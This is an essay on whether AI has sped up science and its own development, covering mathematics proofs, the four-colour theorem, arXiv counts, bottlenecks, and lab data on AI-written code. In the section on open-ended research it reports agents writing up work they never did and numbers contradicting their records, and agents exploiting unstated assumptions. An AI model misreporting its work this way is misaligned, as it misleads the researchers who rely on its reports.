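The medallists' concession about AI's abilities is more relevant because it supports the premise that AI now does work that used to need researchers. It is also better evidence than similar statements by the heads of AI companies, since the medallists gain nothing by exaggerating and dislike the consequences.

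*Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) argues that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see for themselves, without relying on what companies say, that the pace of AI development should worry everyone. Ben Green of Oxford and his colleagues sent the letter to the president of Britain's national academy of sciences on 16 September, with 42 signatures from mathematicians who are Fellows. Tao supported it but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry, and this exclusion makes the letter harder to dismiss as hype. Mathematicians are good witnesses to how quickly AI has improved at mathematics, but they cannot tell from speed alone whether progress will keep accelerating, because steady exponential growth can also be alarmingly fast.

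Their surprise bears on whether the future has become harder to predict. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says he put off writing about AI twice in two weeks because a new breakthrough arrived each time, first the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and then Navier–Stokes. Litt's January estimate was out of date by May, and Tao's October guess of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis was wrong within weeks. These errors were all underestimates. Forecasters can correct for a consistent bias, as Litt did in February, so these errors are weaker evidence of a truly unpredictable future than errors in both directions would be. Tsimerman, who expected the trend to continue, has not been wrong so far.

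Tsimerman's forecast would matter most if skill at mathematics carried over to building better AI. Harris says in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the industry has committed extraordinary resources to the idea that mechanising proof is the key to general reasoning. If that idea is right, the theorems are a sign of progress towards machines that can do AI research, whatever mathematicians learn from them. The Leiden authors are right that nobody can establish this from the theorems alone, and doing so would take evidence from AI development.

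## Whether AI in research is only a tool

The incremental view holds that AI is a tool and that its effect on research is gradual, but either claim can be true without the other. The telescope was a tool, but within weeks of seeing Jupiter's moons through one in 1610, Galileo had evidence that not everything in the heavens goes around the Earth. Conversely, researchers are not tools, yet science took on enormous numbers of them during the twentieth century without changing suddenly. An AI scientist that chose all its own questions might also have a gradual effect if every drug it designed still had to go through years of clinical trials.

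### Four questions

Whether AI counts as only a tool in research depends on how much of the work people still do when they use it. That work can be divided into choosing the problem, finding the method, checking the result, and understanding the result well enough to explain why it is true. If people do all four, the AI is a tool in the ordinary sense. The word fits less well as people do fewer of them, whether the machine does them instead or nobody does.

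| | Chooses the problem | Finds the method | Checks the result | Understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Astronomers | Astronomers | Other astronomers | Astronomers |
| Four-colour proof, 1976 | Mathematicians | Mathematicians | A computer and people | People follow the plan, but not every case |
| Particle-physics classifier | Physicists | Physicists design the search, the program finds the sorting rule | Physicists | Physicists, though not always the rule |
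| Agent that runs an analysis | Physicists | The agent, mostly from published work | Other agents and a physicist | Physicists who read it closely |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians | Alpöge, then Claude | Computers | Specialists have begun to |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. Philosophers disagree about how to define mathematical understanding, as Boston Review recounts. On one account it means reconstructing the plan behind a proof, and on another, having the abilities that let someone reason successfully. The case that a language model understands the hard theorems it proves is stronger on the second account. The table counts only people's understanding, since that is what mathematicians fear losing.

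### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to make every county differ from its neighbours. The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough for any map, if regions that meet only at a point do not count as neighbours. It became the first major theorem that mathematicians proved with a computer.

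Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. Draw a dot for each region and a line between each pair of neighbours, then add lines until they divide the whole drawing into triangles. The extra lines can only make colouring harder. Call the numbers of dots, lines and triangles v, e and f, counting the area outside as a triangle. Each triangle has three sides and each line borders two triangles, so 3f = 2e. Combined with Euler's formula, v − e + f = 2, this gives

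6v − 2e = 12

Each line adds one neighbour to each of two dots, so the average number of neighbours per dot is 2e/v, which equals 6 − 12/v. This is less than six, so some dot has at most five neighbours.

If a dot has three neighbours or fewer, one can remove it, colour the rest with four colours, then put it back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. Four neighbours may use up all the colours, for example red, green, blue and yellow in that order around the dot. If a chain of alternating red and blue dots joins the red neighbour to the blue one, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow on the green neighbour's side of the chain then turns that neighbour yellow and frees green for the dot. If there is no such chain, swapping red and blue in every red-blue chain that starts at the red neighbour turns that neighbour blue and frees red.

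Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that treated five neighbours in a similar way. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood showed that it fails for five neighbours.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois replaced the troublesome case with 1,834 larger arrangements of dots. They had to show that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of these arrangements, and that no smallest counterexample can contain any of them. For the first part they used a method from Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who had developed much of the approach but could not get enough time on a supercomputer. They gave each dot a charge equal to six minus its number of neighbours, so that the charges added up to 12, and then moved charge between dots by fixed rules. The total is still 12 after the moves, so some dot must end up with a positive charge,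 and mathematicians can list the arrangements around it that allow this.

That argument filled more than 400 pages of microfiche, which Haken's daughter helped check by hand. A computer took over a thousand hours to rule out the arrangements one by one.

Many mathematicians disliked the result. Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", and H. S. M. Coxeter doubted that anyone could turn it into an ordinary proof. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, who was writing a master's thesis on it, found a significant error, but it was in the part that people had checked. Appel and Haken corrected it in a book in 1989. Other mathematicians later reduced the list to 633 arrangements, which still requires a computer to check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner verified a proof with software similar to Lean.

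The complaints that the Riemann proof is too long to read and has taught mathematicians little therefore repeat ones made half a century ago. If the computer of 1976 was a tool, a machine can check a proof that nobody fully grasps and still be a tool. But Appel, Haken and Heesch had worked out the strategy themselves, and the computer only carried out a finite check that they had specified. In the Riemann proof, Claude also found part of the method.

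### The case for continuity

Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge computer scientist, argues that people have always used tools to make better tools, from flint to compilers, and that companies using AI to write their software are doing the same thing. His example in Live Science is that OpenAI and Mark Handley of University College London recently used agents to rewrite all the networking software in OpenAI's data centres.

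The historical premise is right, but the other one assumes what is in dispute. A compiler uses fixed rules to translate a program that somebody has already designed, whereas an agent that rewrites a company's networking software presumably makes some of the design decisions itself. Even if both premises hold, little follows from them about speed. The same long series of tools led from flint to the steam engine and the computer, so belonging to it does not limit how much change AI can bring.

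Pushmeet Kohli, who leads scientific work at Google DeepMind, expects far more from AI than Crowcroft does but calls it "a tool nonetheless". In the *Daedalus* essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) compares AI to the telescope, as Burtsev and colleagues did in *Nature*. He reasons that many of the hardest scientific problems are searches through more possibilities than people could ever examine, and that AI can do the searching while scientists decide what to look for and how to interpret the findings.

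The word "tool" describes some of DeepMind's systems well. GNoME, for example, predicts which combinations of atoms will form stable materials, and it produced 380,000 promising candidates. DeepMind estimated that this equaled 800 years of progress, though chemists still have to make and test the materials.

Kohli's description of AI as a tool fits the agents in his essay less well. DeepMind's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and Kohli writes that AI is moving towards a stage where it "begins to do science". Scientists who work with such agents have met what he calls a specification problem. Unless they state the problem with extreme precision, an agent tends to find a solution that violates an assumption they never wrote down. A telescope doesn't cause this problem, because it doesn't work out its own way to reach a goal. Kohli's solution is for people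 to become "the architects of questions". He calls AI a tool because people set its goals, even when they do not find the method.

Kohli's view also shows that someone can regard AI as a tool without expecting gradual change. He expects AI to enable dozens of breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel prize within five years. He wrote that AI had yet to solve one of the grand challenges of mathematics but that it was "only a matter of time", and AI solved one less than a year later.

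### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known argument that AI will have gradual effects, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and that it will transform the economy and society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

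Their argument starts from the premise that a technology changes society when people use it, not when somebody invents it. Between invention and use, companies have to turn methods into products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. There is a limit to how fast each step can happen, and many of these limits lie outside the AI, so improving the AI does not remove them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. It also reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

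They have a separate argument for seeing AI as a tool. People become more capable as they master new tools, including AI, so biology does not fix human ability, they say. They therefore think AI should be compared with trained people who use AI. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do meaningfully better than such people at forecasting elections.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the same guide that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone doubt their view, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. So the proofs of November 2026 do not refute them. But their speed limits matter much less in pure mathematics than in medicine or transport, because a proof needs no factory, customers or regulator. Leading mathematicians were describing a crisis in their profession within months of the first major results. One small profession is weak evidence about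 the whole economy, though most of the evidence in the singularity debate comes from mathematics.

They have also made their view more openly conditional. In 2025 they argued that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because of the bottlenecks outside the technology, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) made the condition part of the thesis, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He added that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. According to the transition view, recursive self-improvement is already under way, so anyone who cites the framework against that view must first show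 that it is not.

### When the machine finds the method

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, that AI is continuous with past technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claim that the effects will be gradual. It rejects the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress.

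The LessWrong objection is sound, and the four-colour theorem suggests why it matters. In 1976 a computer did most of the work of ruling out cases, yet mathematicians credit the theorem to Appel and Haken because they, not the computer, had the plan. By that standard, the credit for disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture belongs mainly to the OpenAI model that came up with the construction.

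No sharp line separates the two cases. A classifier finds a sorting rule of a kind physicists chose in advance, an analysis agent picks among strategies physicists have published, and a model that disproves a conjecture may combine ideas nobody had put together. Each is a little more independent than the one before. But small differences can add up to a large one, and finding the method is most of what people mean by solving a problem.

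In *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, Margaret Harris (2025) reported on a meeting in Heidelberg where Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist in London, marvelled that AI was doing mathematics so well "without any understanding of mathematics". He said he really wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and would accept it if mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles" to get one. The proof came 14 months later. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, appeared to expect AI to pose the questions too, which is the only task in the table that people still do entirely themselves.

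### Solving a problem and running a science

Sceptics can accept all this and still object that finding a method for a problem people have set is not the same as directing research. Scientists also have to decide which ideas deserve months of work, notice when an approach has failed, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An AI working on a famous conjecture avoids much of this, because the goal is already clear and a program like Lean can reject every wrong proof.

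Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues tested these abilities in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers about AI and asked the original researchers to review what the agents wrote. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, and access to the web and powerful chips, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with an additional run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

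The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature and run hundreds of experiments without help. They had also proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of poor or artificial data. When AI reviewing tools pointed out faults, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day, and neither spent even half its budget. Two papers are a very small sample, though. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

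*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger test with a similar result. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own research, along with the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

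This is strong evidence that the agents of autumn 2026 could not be trusted with open-ended research. However, it does not quite support the sceptics' distinction between setting a problem and solving it, because in both tests people had chosen the question and the agents failed at pursuing it. The more important difference seems to be whether a machine can check the answer, as it can in mathematics. Where it cannot, the agent has to judge its own work, which these agents did badly.

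Timothy B. Lee argues in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* that scientists constantly form hunches as they look at new data, many of which they could not put into words, whereas a language model acquires such implicit knowledge only during training. ChatGPT recognised an unpublished essay of his from its style, but could not give a specific reason. It recognised the style because it had seen much of his writing in training, and Lee doubts that it could learn a new author's style nearly as well afterwards. An agent that runs experiments can take notes, but Lee argues that it cannot develop a feel for the results.

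Lee's argument applies better to laboratory science than to mathematics. Claude did not need new observations of the world to work on the Riemann hypothesis.

AI could be more than a tool even if the sceptics are right that it cannot run a science. A doctoral student often works on a problem that a supervisor chose, could not yet run a laboratory, and may need to be told that an approach is hopeless. Nobody would call the student a tool, partly because the student is a person, but also because a student who finds the proof has done the research. "Tool" is still the right word for a classifier or for GNoME, but not for a model that finds the central idea of a proof, even if people chose the theorem.

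## Whether science as a whole has sped up

The second premise of the transition view is that science as a whole has sped up. Whether it has depends on the measure. Researchers post about twice as many papers as they did two years ago, and famous mathematical problems have been solved at an unprecedented rate. Progress per researcher had been declining for decades before AI, and it is unclear whether AI has stopped the decline. Outside science, productivity in the American economy was growing no faster than usual in July 2026.

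### The slowdown before AI

Economists often describe long-run growth as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that the number of researchers had risen steeply in many industries while each researcher's contribution to growth had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years (the passage appears in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*).

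Growth can continue despite this if the number of researchers rises fast enough. The measure is also demanding, because it is based on percentage growth. An engineer who adds the same number of components to a chip every year becomes less productive by this standard, since each addition is a smaller percentage of the total.

If research productivity kept halving every 13 years and the number of researchers stayed the same, AI would have to raise productivity by about 5.5% a year just to keep it level. If every researcher became two or three times as productive, as the scientists Altman cited said they had, that would undo 13 to 21 years of decline, and then the decline would resume.

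### The number of papers

The clearest change is in the number of papers. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post most of their work on arXiv, a public website, usually before journal review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the site's totals for three Septembers, and RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* adds the one for 2025.

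| September | New papers | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

The number of papers took eight years to double and then only two years to nearly double again. That fits explosive growth, but also a one-time jump to a higher level, and the count doesn't measure how valuable the papers are.

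On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The blogger telescoper (2026) had noticed that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns.

In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) tried to separate a surge in mathematics from the general growth of the site. Mathematics had 47,127 listings between January and August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025, while physics listings rose by 16.5%. They then estimated the expected number of mathematics listings from a weighted mix of other fields that had tracked mathematics closely until the end of 2025. The estimate was 42,113, and the actual number was 11.9% higher.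 In each of the four previous years, the gap was less than 2%.

Researchers in the comparison fields use AI too, so the 11.9% figure can at most measure AI's additional effect in mathematics. The method also can't prove that AI was the cause. But the timing is consistent with it, since the break came when models became good at proofs, not when ChatGPT first appeared. The pattern of authorship is also consistent, with the share of authors on ten or more papers in eight months rising from 0.21% to 0.49%.

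Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five fields, looking for trends that changed after 2022. Some words, such as "underscore", had become much more common, and others, such as "good", had become rarer. Most other trends continued as before, including those in paper length, team size and the number of figures. The variety of topics stayed flat in mathematics and physics. It fell in computer science, but that decline had begun long before language models.

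Their data stop at the end of 2025, just before the surge that Nee and colleagues found in mathematics, so the two results are compatible. They also measured what papers look like, which is weak evidence of the pace of discovery. Mathematicians could prove twice as many important theorems a year without changing the length of their papers or the words they use.

### What happens to scientists who use AI

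*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues; preprint 2024, published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on scientists. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI, and its judgements matched those of human experts well. The model identified 310,957 papers that had used AI, 0.75% of the total.

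Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. AI users who became research project leaders did so 1.37 years sooner. Teams that used AI had 1.33 fewer people on average, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues then represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculated how widely random batches of papers spread. Batches of AI papers covered a range 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Scientists use AI most where data are plentiful, and Hao and colleagues think this draws them towards established problems and away from new ones.

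The threefold difference does not mean that AI makes a scientist three times as productive, because Hao and colleagues counted anyone with at least one AI paper as a user, and people who publish a lot had more chances to qualify. The advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The 4.63% narrowing is a difference between two groups of papers, and one group is so small that it could hardly have shrunk the range of all science by that much. This may be why Bekkerman and colleagues found no narrowing in physics when they compared one year with the next.

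The study is also weak evidence about the AI of 2026. Most of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning, and the classifier couldn't detect AI use that wasn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. Hao and colleagues also excluded mathematics and computer science, the fields where language models have since been most successful.

Other research suggests that the narrowing isn't inevitable. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to more novel papers and more citations, although how much it helps depends on how researchers use it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. In these models, weak AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists stay with them. They move to less familiar topics only when AI is good enough. If Gans is right, data on older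 AI could be misleading even about whether AI narrows or broadens research.

### Solved problems and progress per researcher

Mathematics has clearly sped up by the count of solved problems. In 2026 AI helped settle questions that had been open for 47, 80 and 167 years. *Four Singularities for Research*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, calls it a "narrow singularity" when AI changes one field so much that nobody can fully imagine what lies beyond. Gowers's fears for the future of his profession come close to that description. But the premise is about science as a whole, and no other science has a comparable list of solved problems. Biology and chemistry have few questions that everyone agreed on decades ago and that a single result can settle, so it is harder to tell whether they have sped up.

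Even in mathematics, measuring productivity requires comparing the number of solved problems with the effort spent on them, which now includes computing. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations reportedly cost $15 million, enough to employ 100 mathematicians for a year at $150,000 each. Few people would have expected them to finish it in that time, so productivity in solving famous problems has probably risen a great deal. The Fields medallists would reply that productivity should be measured by the understanding gained rather than the number of problems solved.

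That disagreement exists in other fields too. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity in the literature and reports that they do not rise and fall together. AI users do better on the measures that universities find easiest to count, but the paper found no similar gains in novelty or breakthroughs. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the production-progress gap. The number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, while measures of how much they change a field have levelled off. Much of this evidence predates the mathematics of 2026, but it is a good reason not to assume that 40,000 papers a month represent twice as much progress as 20,000.

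### How bottlenecks limit the gain

A bottleneck can keep a project slow even when AI does most of the work almost instantly. Suppose the project used to take one unit of time, and AI makes a share s of it run k times faster. That share now takes s/k, and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of a project 100 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of its original time, so it runs 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would run only 5 times faster.

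Making the AI another ten times faster raises the factor from 4.8 to just under 5. Doubling the speed of the remaining fifth instead raises it to 9.3. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, complains that funders and AI companies ignore this, and repeats a comparison with widening a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

The slow steps differ between fields. The shares in this table are illustrative, with AI working 100 times faster in each case.

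| Project | Work that AI speeds up | Share | Speed-up | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | Finding and writing the argument | 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| A new drug | 4 years of laboratory work out of 12 | 33% | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| A collider measurement | 2 years of analysis out of 12 | 17% | 1.20 | 1.2 |

Mathematicians don't have to wait for anything in the outside world, which helps to explain why AI has changed their field first. Theoretical physics is similar. Schwartz estimated that Claude had made his calculation six to eleven times faster. If so, the steps that AI could not speed up, such as his own checking, would have taken up at most 9–17% of the time the calculation needed without Claude.

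A drug trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. The formula covers only the duration of one project, though, and AI could also make projects more likely to succeed. Most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI picked candidates that were twice as likely to work, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took just as long.

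Particle physicists must wait for the collider to produce data, however quickly AI can analyse it. Here too, AI can shorten the wait as well as the analysis. The classifiers used in the Higgs searches extracted more information from each collision, so the searches needed less collider time.

The formula also assumes that people do the remaining steps as carefully as before. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that they may not. When researchers can work faster, they give up more progress on their next paper for each extra week they spend improving the current one, so they have a reason to polish each paper less. This is only a model, but its conclusion conflicts with the common hope that AI will free scientists to think more deeply.

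### Checking and reading as bottlenecks

Somebody has to check a result before others can rely on it, and checking has not kept pace with writing. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without limits. They introduced limits, but the public list on STOC's website still shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, up from eight.

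The committee's worry goes beyond numbers. People can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the answer or knowing why anyone asked. They could not then explain the work at a conference, which is half the reason for holding one. The committee adopted these rules as an experiment:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, and every author must be human.
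- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- An author must explain each paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but must disclose substantial use.

In its call for papers, STOC asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper. For 1,665 papers, that is at least 555 hours of video. Reviewers don't have to watch it all, but the rule shows that the committee considers human understanding of the papers scarce. Someone who understands a paper can make the video in an afternoon, but it is hard for anyone else.

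Other conferences have the same problem. The STOC committee reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. For the latest round, ICLR had limited authors to 20 papers each, and newcomers to one.

Reading is a bottleneck even when nobody doubts that a result is correct. Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that nobody can look through all the new papers that appear each day and pick out the valuable ones without AI tools. At 50 pages a day, a mathematician would need almost 14 years to read Claude's 250,000-page write-up of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

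### The case that AI speeds up the slow steps too

One objection to the bottleneck argument is that AI will speed up the slow steps too. Uriel Feige, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, thinks AI can already make reviewing faster and better, and lists this among the reasons to redesign how conferences work in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026). AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, gives every submission for 2027 an AI review of its factual correctness. STOC offered authors automated feedback before they submitted to its 2026 meeting.

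The objection is strongest in mathematics. Computers can check even a very long proof in minutes. Once a theorem is in Lean, another AI can build on it the same day, whether or not anyone has read it. In that case, reading slows down human mathematicians but not the production of theorems.

Outside mathematics, an AI reviewer can find errors but can't guarantee that none are left. In the particle-physics system Just Furnish Context, reviewer agents apparently let through an arbitrary assumption about top quarks, perhaps because they ran on the same model as the agents that had made it. Reviewers also have to decide whether a correct paper is worth reading. Buzzard says AI papers often explain their results badly, which checking for correctness won't fix.

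AI can help to design experiments as well as check results. It can suggest which material to make next, tune an instrument, or choose the patients in whom a drug's effect should be easiest to see. Better choices mean fewer wasted experiments, which could matter more than faster analysis. But they don't make cells divide faster or a new accelerator open sooner. So the objection is right that bottlenecks can move, and the limits in the table are not permanent. How far the bottlenecks move depends on how much of the remaining time is spent on human judgement, which AI may come to share, and how much on waiting for physical processes.

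### Tests for an economic singularity

If science sped up enough, the effects would eventually appear in the economy. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for this long before the current boom, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines an economic singularity as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make the rate of economic growth rise rapidly. His main question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour. If it can replace them easily, cheaper computing takes over more and more of production and growth accelerates. If it can't, the tasks computers cannot do limit growth, as the slow steps limit the pace of a research project.

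In the journal version of his paper, Nordhaus (2021) set out six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks three of them, along with other indicators, using US economic data. The right-hand column gives the lab's ratings of 1 July 2026, from *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital, such as machines and software, easily replaces labour | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |
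| Productivity growth rises | Not met |
| A growing share of income goes to the owners of capital | Met, strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Not tracked, because a singularity could push it either way |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Met, with mild to strong evidence |
| More productivity growth escapes the official statistics | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |

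Of the lab's 12 indicators, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The neutral ones included growth in output and productivity. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Because of the lab's method, even the strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. The lab estimates how much each indicator would normally vary around its 2010 level, and calls the evidence strong if the latest figure is higher than 95% of the simulated values. An indicator can earn a strong rating by continuing a rise that began before 2010. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in capital, the two indicators rated strong, were both rising long before ChatGPT. The lab deliberately counts persistent trends as evidence, which is defensible, but such trends can't show that anything changed in 2026.

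Flat productivity is only weak evidence that research has not sped up. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to measured output, and a new drug adds to it only once patients can buy it, so productivity could rise years after research speeds up. Flat productivity is much stronger evidence that an economic singularity had not begun by July, because by Nordhaus's definition growth would already be rising if it had.

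## Whether AI now speeds up its own development

AI already does much of the work of building better AI, and it probably makes that work faster. For this to become an intelligence explosion, progress would have to keep accelerating even if AI developers added no chips or staff. The most detailed public estimate is that AI has not reached that point.

Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pointed out that some people use the term even for the weak form, while others keep it for growth faster than exponential or for a process that needs no people. The weak form is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that for years people have used one generation of models to write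 code for the systems that create the next.

AI can write code, run experiments, choose what to try, or build a complete successor without people. The evidence gets thinner in that order.

### Writing code and running experiments

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

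Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold speedup is weak evidence of how much faster the company can train its real models.

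OpenAI has reported gains in systems it runs. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, published on 29 July 2026, says that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips. Together with the model's other kernel work, this reduced the cost of serving users by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, a smaller network that guesses the next few words for the main one to check. It then launched and monitored the draft model's training, which made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

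These savings are better evidence than a test score because they come from a working product. But they make a model cheaper to run, not more intelligent, and they speed up AI development only if the company spends them on research. METR ran a different kind of test, comparing the costs of people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results underwhelming but adds that the newest models could change that.

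OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of their own. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month. The company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents cannot account for all of the increase.

### Choosing what to try

Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the answer with what the person had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April. On another 127 occasions, when the person had made a strong move, the models did better only about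 20% of the time. So a model was often useful as a second opinion when a researcher was going wrong, but it was a poor replacement for a researcher who was making good decisions.

Agents have done better on a whole project when people set the target. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

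OpenAI's records also show that people do most of the steering. High-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention at least once.

AI's role in research is growing quickly, though. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index that Anthropic published in September to measure how much of its AI research Claude does. In August Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

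### Building a successor without people

No company has reported an AI that built its successor without people. The main evidence that an AI could do this comes from benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its June essay, surveyed these benchmarks in May 2026. The figures below come from his *Automating AI Research*.

| Test | Task | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
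| SWE-Bench | Fix real faults in software | 2% (2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
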